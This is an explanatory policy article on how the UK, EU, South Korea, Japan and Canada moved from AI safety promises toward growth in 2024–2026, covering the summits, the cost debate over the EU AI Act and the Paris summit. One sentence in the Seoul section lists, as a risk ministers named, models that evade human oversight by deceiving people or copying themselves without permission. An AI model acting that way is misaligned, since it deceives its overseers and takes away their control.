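# The turn from AI safety to growth among US allies after 2024

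## What allied governments had promised on AI safety by the end of 2024

Between late 2024 and 2026, several governments allied with the United States changed how they spoke about artificial intelligence and, to a disputed extent, how they regulated it. In 2023 and 2024 they had promised rules against serious harm from the most capable AI systems. From early 2025 they presented AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and they delayed, softened or dropped some of those rules. By the end of 2024, one law was in force, several others were at earlier stages, and the governments had issued many international statements that nobody could enforce.

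This section covers the United Kingdom, the European Union, South Korea, Japan and Canada. By the end of 2024, each had signed the main international texts on AI safety and had a law, a bill or at least a plan under discussion. The EU is an ally only in a loose sense, since it has no defence treaty with Washington, but most of its members belong to NATO and it makes AI law for all of them. This section therefore treats France, Germany and Italy as part of the EU.

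### Frontier models and the countries that build them

Most of the international promises concerned frontier models. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government guidance note for the first summit on the subject, defined these as general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best models of the day. Under this definition, a frontier model of 2023 no longer qualified by the end of 2024, and a rule for frontier models applies only to the few companies building the most capable models at the time.

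Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly compilation of AI statistics from a Stanford University institute, gives a rough guide. It uses a list of "notable" models, a wider class than frontier models, that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand, and it assigns each model to the countries where its authors worked. It counts 40 American models for 2024, 15 Chinese, three French, and one each from Canada and South Korea. The chart covers only selected countries and leaves out Britain and Japan. The next edition, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 50 American models for 2025, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from Canada, France and Britain. The two years are hard to compare because Epoch keeps adding models to its list (the web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter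 already has 59 American and 35 Chinese models), but the United States and China account for most of the models in every version.

A Canadian or Japanese government that wanted to regulate frontier models was therefore proposing to regulate other countries' products. One reason to do so was that the harms it feared would spread beyond the country where a model was trained. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers claimed a role in managing the risks of any frontier model available in their jurisdictions, and a separate, growing role in promoting outside tests of models developed there. A country with no frontier developer could still claim the first role.

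Officials also saw a problem in letting developers test their own systems. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government argued that company testing followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that only governments could test for some national security dangers, because the tests require secret knowledge.

Safety rules also had an economic rationale. Patrick Vallance, the British science minister, told the House of Lords in November 2024 that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, and that this was why the government had committed itself to binding requirements on the leading developers (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). A country that builds few AI models has to get most of its economic gain from adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms and public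 services. On Vallance's reasoning, safety rules help growth by making people trust AI enough to use it.

### What "AI safety" covered

Officials used "AI safety" in both a broad and a narrow sense, sometimes in the same document. In its summit guidance, the UK government acknowledged that the term had no agreed definition and took it to mean preventing and mitigating almost any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, and whether it affected one person or a whole nation. The government then limited the summit to two categories: misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which advanced systems act against the values and intentions of the people responsible for them. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and existing forums such as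 the OECD and the Council of Europe.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which Britain set up at the same time, had a broader brief. It was to test advanced models and do research on them. The UK government gave it four priorities: capabilities that help criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The priority on society covered privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which the summit had set aside. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* quotes an official statement covering the same range, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

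The two senses of "AI safety" make a later change harder to measure. A government can drop bias from its list of harms and still be working on AI safety in the narrow sense.

AI security is a narrower aim still, that of protecting a state and its citizens from AI-enabled attack, crime and weapons. Whether it includes loss of control is disputed. AISI's founding paper used "security" in a more technical sense, to mean whether an outsider could break a model's safeguards or obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The paper put both safety and security within the institute's scope, and at that stage nobody had to choose between them.

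### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The wording was cautious, with signatories affirming, encouraging and resolving. They resolved to build risk-based policies in their own countries, while recognising that approaches might differ, and recommended considering a "pro-innovation and proportionate" style of regulation. A government could have cited that language to justify later trimming its rules in the name of innovation.

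The more concrete results were separate from the declaration. TIME later reported that Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute to give their governments the technical skill to evaluate new models. The UK government commissioned a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to report on the state of the science. Four large developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release.

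The companies were slow to keep that last promise. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give AISI the access they had agreed to. By November Vallance could tell the Lords that the institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before and after release, so at least some of the companies were late rather than unwilling. AISI had no power to hurry them, as its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

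South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Growth was already on the agenda, well before anyone spoke of a turn away from safety. The hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the original focus on safety, and ministers declared that they intended to support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

The Seoul meeting produced more detail on safety than Bletchley had. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, including all five governments considered here, signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which announced a "shared ambition" to build an international network of safety institutes and similar bodies. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave examples of severe risks, including models that give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological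 weapons, and models that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would count as severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended the ministerial talks but, as MLex (2024) noted, did not join the agreements.

Sixteen companies also made promises, and these came closer to a working rule than any government text did. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it would keep its models below them, and state what it would do if a model reached one.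 In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai.

The weak point of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation.

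Meanwhile, more governments set up AI safety institutes. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, listed new ones in Japan and Singapore alongside the British and American bodies, and an EU AI Office with a safety unit. Their network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Kenya took the last place instead of Germany or Italy, which had both signed the Seoul statement. The United States was the first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the agenda covered synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models that others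 adapt to many tasks) and risk assessment for advanced systems. The work was technical, and the network could not bind its members and depended heavily on the United States, whose government was about to change.

### What was voluntary and what was binding

Everything agreed between Bletchley and San Francisco was soft law, meaning declarations, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no court enforces. Soft law can still change behaviour, since critics can hold a company to a safety framework it has published. It differs from a safety-first policy, under which developers must meet safety conditions before release or use, even if this slows development or reduces investment. The Seoul commitments are set out like such a policy, but they are voluntary. Only national or EU legislation could make them binding, and at the end of 2024 the five governments had made very different amounts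 of progress towards such legislation.

- The EU had a law in force, the AI Act, whose duties were to start applying in stages from February 2025.
- South Korea was passing one: its National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 and promulgation followed in January, which is why Stanford HAI counts it among the laws of 2025.
- Canada had a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which had been before Parliament since June 2022.
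- Britain had promised a bill, first in the Labour Party's manifesto and then in *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which committed ministers to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.
- Japan relied on guidelines for companies and was considering a statute.

At the end of 2024, no company in any of the five yet had duties under a general AI law. When governments later delayed or dropped measures, most of those measures had not yet taken effect.

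The planned laws also differed in scope. Britain meant to regulate a handful of frontier developers and leave every other use of AI to existing regulators. As the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the EU's Act is far broader. It covers ordinary systems used in hiring, credit or policing, so delaying it would leave different people unprotected, and from different harms, than delaying the British law.

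Even the British promise was less firm than it sounded, because ministers left it unclear whether a developer would have to let the government test a model at all. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the coming bill, still unpublished, would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations, Tech Monitor reported. Vallance, a minister in the same department, opened his speech to the Lords on 21 November with AI's contribution to the economy and £24.3 billion of newly pledged AI investment. He repeated the commitment to binding requirements, but on mandatory safety testing he said the voluntary model was the correct one.

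## The argument that safety rules cost a country growth

Patrick Vallance's case for binding rules was that people who trust AI will use it, and that use brings growth. The competitiveness argument runs the other way. It is the claim that a government should weaken or delay AI safety rules because they cost the country growth, investment or companies. Ministers and trade bodies usually give only a piece of it. In full, it has five premises:

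1. The country lags behind the leaders in AI.
2. AI will decide which economies grow.
3. Safety rules raise costs for domestic firms.
4. Those costs explain a material part of the lag.
5. Rules that one country adopts alone reduce little risk, because companies build frontier models elsewhere.

Premises 1 to 4 concern the economic cost of the rules, and premise 5 concerns their benefit to the country. If premise 5 is true, the rules bring the country almost no benefit, so a government can argue against them without showing that the cost is large.

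### Where Europe and Japan lag

The best-known account of Europe's lag is *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024), a report on the EU's economy that the European Commission requested from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi reported that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 were American. American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Three American firms held over 65% of the European cloud market, and the largest European operator held 2%. Europe was also slow to use AI. Only 11% of EU companies used it, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. Draghi found that 30% of large businesses used AI in 2023, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones.

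In 2023 private investors put about $0.68 billion into Japanese AI, compared with $67 billion in the United States, $8 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which gives these figures, traces Japan's preference for promoting AI over regulating it partly to a fear of falling behind. It adds that Japanese people and businesses were much slower to take up generative AI.

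The lag is narrower than the headline figures suggest. Draghi credited Europe with about 22% of world activity in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services. Euronews (2026) reported that the EU also has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States, although many of them leave. The investment totals call for some caution too, because Open Future (2026) found the data on AI investment in the EU so fragmented that anyone using them must first separate different kinds of financial commitment. Europe and Japan are still behind in frontier models and venture capital, by too much for measurement error to explain.

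### How much growth depends on AI

Draghi based his argument about AI on Europe's experience with the internet. EU labour productivity reached 95% of the American level in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%. He attributed the decline mainly to Europe's failure to exploit the internet, both in founding technology companies and in spreading their products through the economy. To test this, he compared productivity growth without computer manufacturing and the information and communication industries. It averaged 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in Europe between 2000 and 2019, and he thought even that difference came mostly from countries missing from the European data. If AI is a similar technological wave, failing to exploit it would set Europe back about as much.

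The argument holds only if AI raises aggregate productivity, and this is its weak point. Draghi himself called estimates of that effect "still uncertain", and supported his case with examples from single industries, such as gains of $60–110 billion a year in pharmaceuticals and medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment*, written by critics of the competitiveness frame, notes that Europeans raised similar alarms about high technology in the 1970s and 1980s and again in 1993. Those alarms may have been right, because on Draghi's figures missing the internet did hurt Europe's economy, so the history weakens his case less than it seems to.

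A more awkward objection, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, is that Draghi's report measured the digital industries very narrowly, at 5.5% of EU GDP, when digital technology matters throughout the economy. Draghi partly agreed, since he wanted AI built into the industries Europe already has. But if most of the gain comes from adoption, a country can prosper using models built by others, and the question about a safety rule is whether it slows their use in hospitals, banks and factories.

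### What Draghi blamed

Draghi, whom politicians often cite as an authority against regulation, did criticise it but put it well down a long chain of causes. He traced Europe's weakness to a static industrial structure. Europe's biggest research spenders are still car makers, while American research money moved from cars and drugs to software and then to digital services. Universities turn too few inventions into products. Public research money is spread thinly, with only a tenth of it spent at EU level.

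Draghi thought Europe's shortage of venture capital was partly a symptom of its problems, although many observers treat it as the cause. EU funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for funds in the United States. Start-ups facing different rules in each member state grow more slowly, so they ask for less money, and the ambitious ones go to America. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. Energy prices are a problem for European industry in general, which pays two to three times American prices for electricity and four to five times for gas.

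Draghi treated regulation as one of the barriers that keep companies from growing large. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harms, such as the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) above a set amount of computing power. The costs of complying with such laws fall hardest on small firms. Large companies, which are often foreign, can bear them more easily, so a rule meant to restrain American companies may protect them from European rivals.

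But much of this complaint is about the divided market. Draghi's examples include national authorities that add their own requirements to EU law, and uneven application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A single strict rule that every country applied identically would resolve much of the complaint. Draghi also didn't estimate how much of the lag regulation explains, which would have been hard because, by his own account, the EU has no common method for measuring the burden of its laws.

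Later assessments have mostly kept Draghi's ordering. *Is Draghi Right* (Kirkegaard, Gros and colleagues, 2025), a review of his report by four experts for the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, calls for both a lighter regulatory burden and a capital markets union. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) recommends risk-tolerant capital, a completed single market, cheaper energy and more ambitious research. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2026), a German liberal foundation, checked progress on 27 of Draghi's proposals for AI and technology and described the problem as one of implementation, coordination and scale. In *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2025) warned that simpler digital law might not be enough to boost innovation.

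Some evidence supports the stronger claim. Euronews lists softer rules abroad among the things that draw AI specialists away from Europe, after better funding and clearer careers. Fortune (2026) cites Amazon Web Services research in which up to four in ten European start-ups would consider leaving to grow, but it ties their frustration to a lack of funding and does not give regulation as a reason. Bruegel (2024) noted that there was little analysis of why Europe had fallen behind, which makes it easy for people to blame whichever cause they already favour.

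### What the €29,277 counts

When critics quantify the burden of the AI Act, they often cite about €29,300 a year for each high-risk AI system. The Act uses this term for systems used where errors can seriously harm people, such as hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, takes the figure from an opinion piece by Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, who credited the statistics website SQ Magazine. That site's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics 2026* lists it as €29,277 for each AI system "per company".

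The original is older than the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked from five requirements that the Commission had floated in a 2020 policy paper. They broke each requirement into tasks, estimated the minutes each task would take, and multiplied by €32 an hour. They then added purchases and extra staff. The yearly cost came to:

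- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

Of the €29,277 total, €10,977 pays for about 343 hours of work. The rest is €12,800 for a fifth of a data scientist's time, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for data.

The €29,277 cost is for one "AI unit", meaning €170,000 worth of AI development, rather than for one system. A large system may contain several units and a small one less than one. The researchers estimated the cost as a proportion, about 17% of development cost, and said the choice of €170,000 was of secondary importance. Quoting €29,277 for a system that cost €2 million to build therefore understates their estimate roughly twelvefold, while quoting it for a €20,000 chatbot overstates it.

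The figure also assumes that a firm starts from nothing. The researchers expected existing good practice and learning to cut costs by about 36% by 2025, which would leave around €18,700. But the figure excludes outside lawyers and consultants, as well as certification, which adds €16,800–23,000 per unit where an independent body examines the product. The researchers also did not estimate the cost of the months a company waits for approval before it can sell. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff.

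The largest omission is the quality management system, a set of documented and audited procedures for how a company develops its products. Setting one up and certifying a first product would cost a company of 100 people €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. The two sides have disagreed from the beginning about whether to count this cost. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff argue that most AI companies already have such systems, so counting them would be misleading, while Ben Mueller, who wrote a critical study of the costs, counts them.

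Mueller's study for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, produced the most quoted total, €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the think tank behind the original research, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI, when most of the duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored what firms already do. CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but its own assumption that 10% of systems would be high-risk is less certain. The German MEP Voss challenged it in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), arguing that the Act defines the category broadly. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gave a range of 5–15% and put the total cost of compliance at only €100–500 million by 2025, excluding verification.

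Newer estimates are higher for small manufacturers. An industry article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts initial costs for a 50-person firm at €320,000–600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The lower figure almost matches Renda and colleagues' upper estimate of €319,000 for a firm of that size with no quality system. After negotiators agreed in May 2026 to spare machinery makers a double assessment, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimated in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the change would save a typical small company up to €600,000 in the first year. According to 송, the Commission estimated in April 2026 that some high-risk systems already under product-safety rules would cost an extra €23,850–40,400. Companies and their associations were lobbying for changes when they published their figures, but the Commission had no such motive, and its newer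 range includes the earlier figure of €29,277.

So premise 3 holds. The rules cost money, and they cost small firms proportionately more. Haak argues convincingly that a start-up has to classify its product, document it and set up monitoring before it knows whether anyone will buy it, while a large company can spread the same expense over existing customers. Foreign competitors can face these costs too, since American companies with high-risk systems may have to comply, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised its readers. This reduces the disadvantage for a European firm selling at home but doesn't remove it, because the European firm usually has fewer sales elsewhere.

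### The cost beside the investment gap

Whether such costs explain much of the lag is a question of scale, and a rough calculation helps. It needs four assumptions.

- Number of systems: Renda and colleagues' higher forecast for the EU's AI market in 2025 was €66.3 billion, or about 390,000 units of €170,000. If 10% are high-risk, that makes 39,000, and the example treats each unit as one system.
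- Cost: every one of them bears the full €29,277 a year.
- Gap: the United States attracted $67 billion of private AI investment in 2023. If the EU's investment stood to America's as 6 to 61, the ratio Draghi gave for start-up funding, it came to about $6.6 billion, which leaves a gap of about $60 billion.
- Exchange rate: one dollar is worth €0.85, as in the cost study, so the gap is about €51 billion.

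The yearly cost is then 39,000 × €29,277, or €1.14 billion, about 2% of the gap. The result depends heavily on who pays and for what:

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly cost | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1.14 billion | 2% |
| Firms already do 36% of the work | €0.73 billion | 1% |
| 15% of systems are high-risk | €1.71 billion | 3% |
| All AI systems are high-risk | €11.4 billion | 22% |
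| Each of the 39,000 belongs to a different 50-person firm that needs a new quality system (€319,000, first year only) | €12.4 billion | 24% |

The last two rows show deliberately extreme cases. Even the basic case probably overstates the cost, because it uses a market forecast more than ten times the EU investment figure in the same calculation.

A defender of premise 4 can fairly reply that a cost deters more investment than its own amount. A founder who faces a 17% surcharge may drop the project, and the country then loses the whole investment. Some small firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated products. Even if all 39,000 projects disappeared, though, the loss would be 39,000 × €170,000, or €6.6 billion, about 13% of the gap. To explain much more of the gap, a defender would have to point to unmeasured harms outside the calculation, such as a reputation for hostility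 to technology or the departure of companies whose products the high-risk rules don't cover.

A more serious problem is that the gap in these figures dates from 2023, before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The high-risk duties still do not apply, since the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Investors could have anticipated the law from April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, but in 2023 no company had yet paid these costs. Light rules were also not enough to attract investment on America's scale. Neither Britain nor Japan had a general AI law in 2023, and Britain attracted about a seventeenth of America's investment and Japan about a hundredth.

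The claim is stronger when applied to EU digital law as a whole, some of which has been in force for years. A study for the European Parliament examined how the AI Act, the GDPR and several other recent laws together affect Europe's AI companies. Overlapping laws may well have slowed European technology, but that would be a much stronger reason to simplify them than to drop AI safety rules in particular.

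### One country's rules and other countries' models

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so premise 5 of the competitiveness argument has a sound basis. A law passed in Canada or Japan will not stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from creating a dangerous capability, and a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers even countries whose rules would have forbidden its release.

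But a country can regulate what companies sell there as well as what they build there. EU law has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and to restrict, recall or withdraw their models, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* explains. Providers have some reason to comply because the EU market has 440 million consumers. Canada or Britain has less leverage, and a developer might withhold its models from a country that regulates alone (the access argument).

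Premise 5 also does not cover local harm. When a bank in Lyon uses a biased system to refuse loans, French applicants suffer, and a European rule can protect them even if an American company trained the underlying model. Most of the duties the EU postponed concern such systems. The premise is therefore a strong argument against a small country's law on frontier AI but a weak one against the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

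It is hard to use premises 3 and 5 against the same law. Britain's planned law covered only frontier developers, so British firms would have borne very little of the expense. The EU's high-risk rules do burden domestic companies, but they can also reduce risk at home.

### Whether rules build the trust that adoption needs

Some supporters of safety rules agree that AI matters for growth but deny that the rules get in the way. They reason that a hospital or a small manufacturer cannot judge whether an AI product is accurate or fair. If it fears buying a bad product, it will not buy at all, so good products lose sales too. Requiring every supplier to test and document its system gives buyers a reason to trust the products, so more of them buy. The European Commission made this argument when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, listing slower uptake due to lack of trust among the problems to solve.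 It expected small suppliers to gain most, because large ones can rely on their brands, and it concluded that exempting small firms could undermine trust in AI.

This argument depends on distrust being what holds adoption back and on rules reducing that distrust. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports either claim. Japan's low rate of AI use is consistent with the argument, since the country places no binding duties on AI companies beyond cooperation with the government, but a shortage of investment or skills would also explain it. Within the EU, Draghi's figures on adoption by company size count against distrust as the main obstacle. Large firms were four times as likely as small ones to use AI, although both buy it under the same laws. He attributed the gap to scale, because big companies can spread the fixed cost, have managers who can reorganise the work, and hold more data.

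Nobody can yet observe whether the AI Act's high-risk rules raise trust, because they will not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027 or to systems inside regulated products until August 2028. In November 2025 the European Commission reported delays in naming national authorities and a lack of technical standards, and warned that these could raise costs and slow innovation. The European Union later described the resulting burden as "heavier than expected" in the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Suppliers have to prepare for standards that do not yet exist and so give buyers no assurance. This is a real cost of regulation, but it is at least as much a reason to finish the standards as to relax the rules.

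Some people in the industry doubt that the state is the right source of trust. One interviewee told Euronews in January 2026 that Europe should stop thinking about how to regulate, and that entrepreneurs would deliver their own safeguards. Medicine offers a better test than either side's predictions, because regulators have approved medical products for decades. In an interview reported in October 2026, Ricardo Baptista Leite, who heads the health organisation HealthAI, said that a medical AI tool needs approval before anyone can use it. He added that a tool can meet every requirement of the AI Act and medical device law and still fail because it lacks a reimbursement code, a procurement route, a budget or trained staff.

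## The Paris summit of February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted a summit at the Grand Palais in Paris, the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. Over 90 countries attended, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025). Leaders promised investment and simpler rules, the American vice president attacked regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

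### From "safety" to "action"

Britain alone hosted the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, and it hosted the second with South Korea. The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and French president Emmanuel Macron co-chaired it with Indian prime minister Narendra Modi. Its central themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access to AI for everyone, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. The introduction to a public radio report by Shivaram (2025) described the series as becoming "less and less about safety".

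That is true of AI safety in the narrow sense of misuse and loss of control, but less clearly true in the broad sense. Britain had kept bias, discrimination and mass automation off the Bletchley agenda, whereas the Paris summit covered several similar subjects, including work, inequality between countries and the market power of large companies.

Ministers at Seoul had planned to bring proposals to Paris for thresholds beyond which a risk would count as severe, but the Paris statement set none. Some companies did publish the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, including Meta, a week before the summit. Yoshua Bengio's group, which Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, published its *International AI Safety Report* in late January. The report summarised the evidence but recommended no policies, leaving any response to governments. The law firm Pinsent Masons took the report to suggest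 that countries must cooperate to benefit from AI.

### Vance's case for "AI opportunity"

JD Vance, three weeks into his term as US vice president, spoke on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about "AI safety", which he recalled as the title of an earlier conference. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises his four priorities:

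- keep American AI the world's "gold standard"
- avoid excessive regulation
- keep AI free of ideological bias
- make AI create jobs for American workers

Most of the argument in Vance's *Remarks* (2025) falls under the second priority. Vance argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, comparable to the one that followed the steam engine, but only if innovators take risks, and that overregulation deters them from doing so. He credited America's open regulatory environment for its lead in investment. He expected the country to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028, and he invited other governments to copy its approach if it suited them. His argument is weak where it credits regulation for America's lead, since Britain and Japan also had light rules but had not attracted comparable investment.

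Vance also questioned the motives of those who ask for safety rules, saying that they were very often companies that already dominate the market. He said governments should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. Draghi had made a similar point about compliance costs. This is a good argument against broad rules that apply to start-ups, but it is much weaker against Britain's promised law, which would not apply to the smaller rivals of frontier developers.

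His examples of harmful regulation were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR. He said some firms had blocked European users to avoid the GDPR's costs. That supports the access argument in general, but it doesn't show what an AI safety rule would cost.

Vance then warned that his government was troubled by reports that some countries planned to tighten the rules on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". This gave even foreign ministers who rejected his whole economic argument a diplomatic reason to go slowly on regulation, in a week when Washington was also imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium.

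Near the end of his speech, US Vice President JD Vance conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but said that governments had to focus on the opportunity, according to RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He did not say which concerns remained. The dangers he had discussed earlier mostly concerned AI security: the theft of American technology, and hostile states using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence.

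Vance left after speaking, and the European leaders who followed him accepted part of his case. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act and said that safety was in the interest of business, but she also promised to cut red tape, according to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025). DW reported that Macron, in his closing speech, also favoured less red tape but thought that people would not trust AI without regulation.

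Macron had been less balanced the evening before, when his audience included many investors. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he called for simpler European rules and said Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He promised to approve data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with one person in charge, a fixed deadline and streamlined procedures. He undertook to keep protections for copyright, human creativity and children. He left "smart regulation" for the next day's talks.

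### The statement and the two refusals

The summit closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories agreed to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, steer AI towards good effects on jobs, make it environmentally sustainable and cooperate on governance. They also wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Safety is one of seven qualities listed, and the text does not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. It contains little about competitiveness. The new emphasis on growth came from the speeches and investment announcements.

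MLex reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed on the day. Other outlets gave totals of 60 or 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64 signatories, including the two unions. Canada, Japan and China were among the countries that signed. The United States, which had joined the Seoul agreements when China stayed out, did not sign.

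The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions reports that the US objected to words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable".

A British government spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that ministers agreed with much of the text but had not signed because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this objection was that the statement was too weak on security, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". The prime minister's office denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’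 concerns*.

Many people doubted this explanation, partly because ministers kept declining to say which passages they objected to. In a written answer in March, Clark, then the minister for AI, said only that Britain had been unable to agree to every part (Clark, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, and Patrick Vallance, the science minister, offered to send her the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July, another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February explanation almost word for word in answer to a different peer.

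Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government would disagree with. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered whether ministers were "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

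At the same summit, Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on work. This supports the government's case, because Britain had evidently not adopted the reported American objection to words like "sustainable". But Britain had earlier signed the Bletchley declaration, which was hardly more precise about global governance. A wish to please Washington would explain why Britain became stricter about wording in February 2025, but the evidence for that motive is circumstantial.

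### Private pledges and public money

Leaders announced very large sums in Paris. Private and foreign investors were to provide most of the money.

| Announcement | Amount | Who was to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in France | €109 billion over several years | Mostly companies and investment funds, French and foreign |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion over five years | International investors |
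| EU share of InvestAI | €50 billion | The EU, at first from existing programmes |

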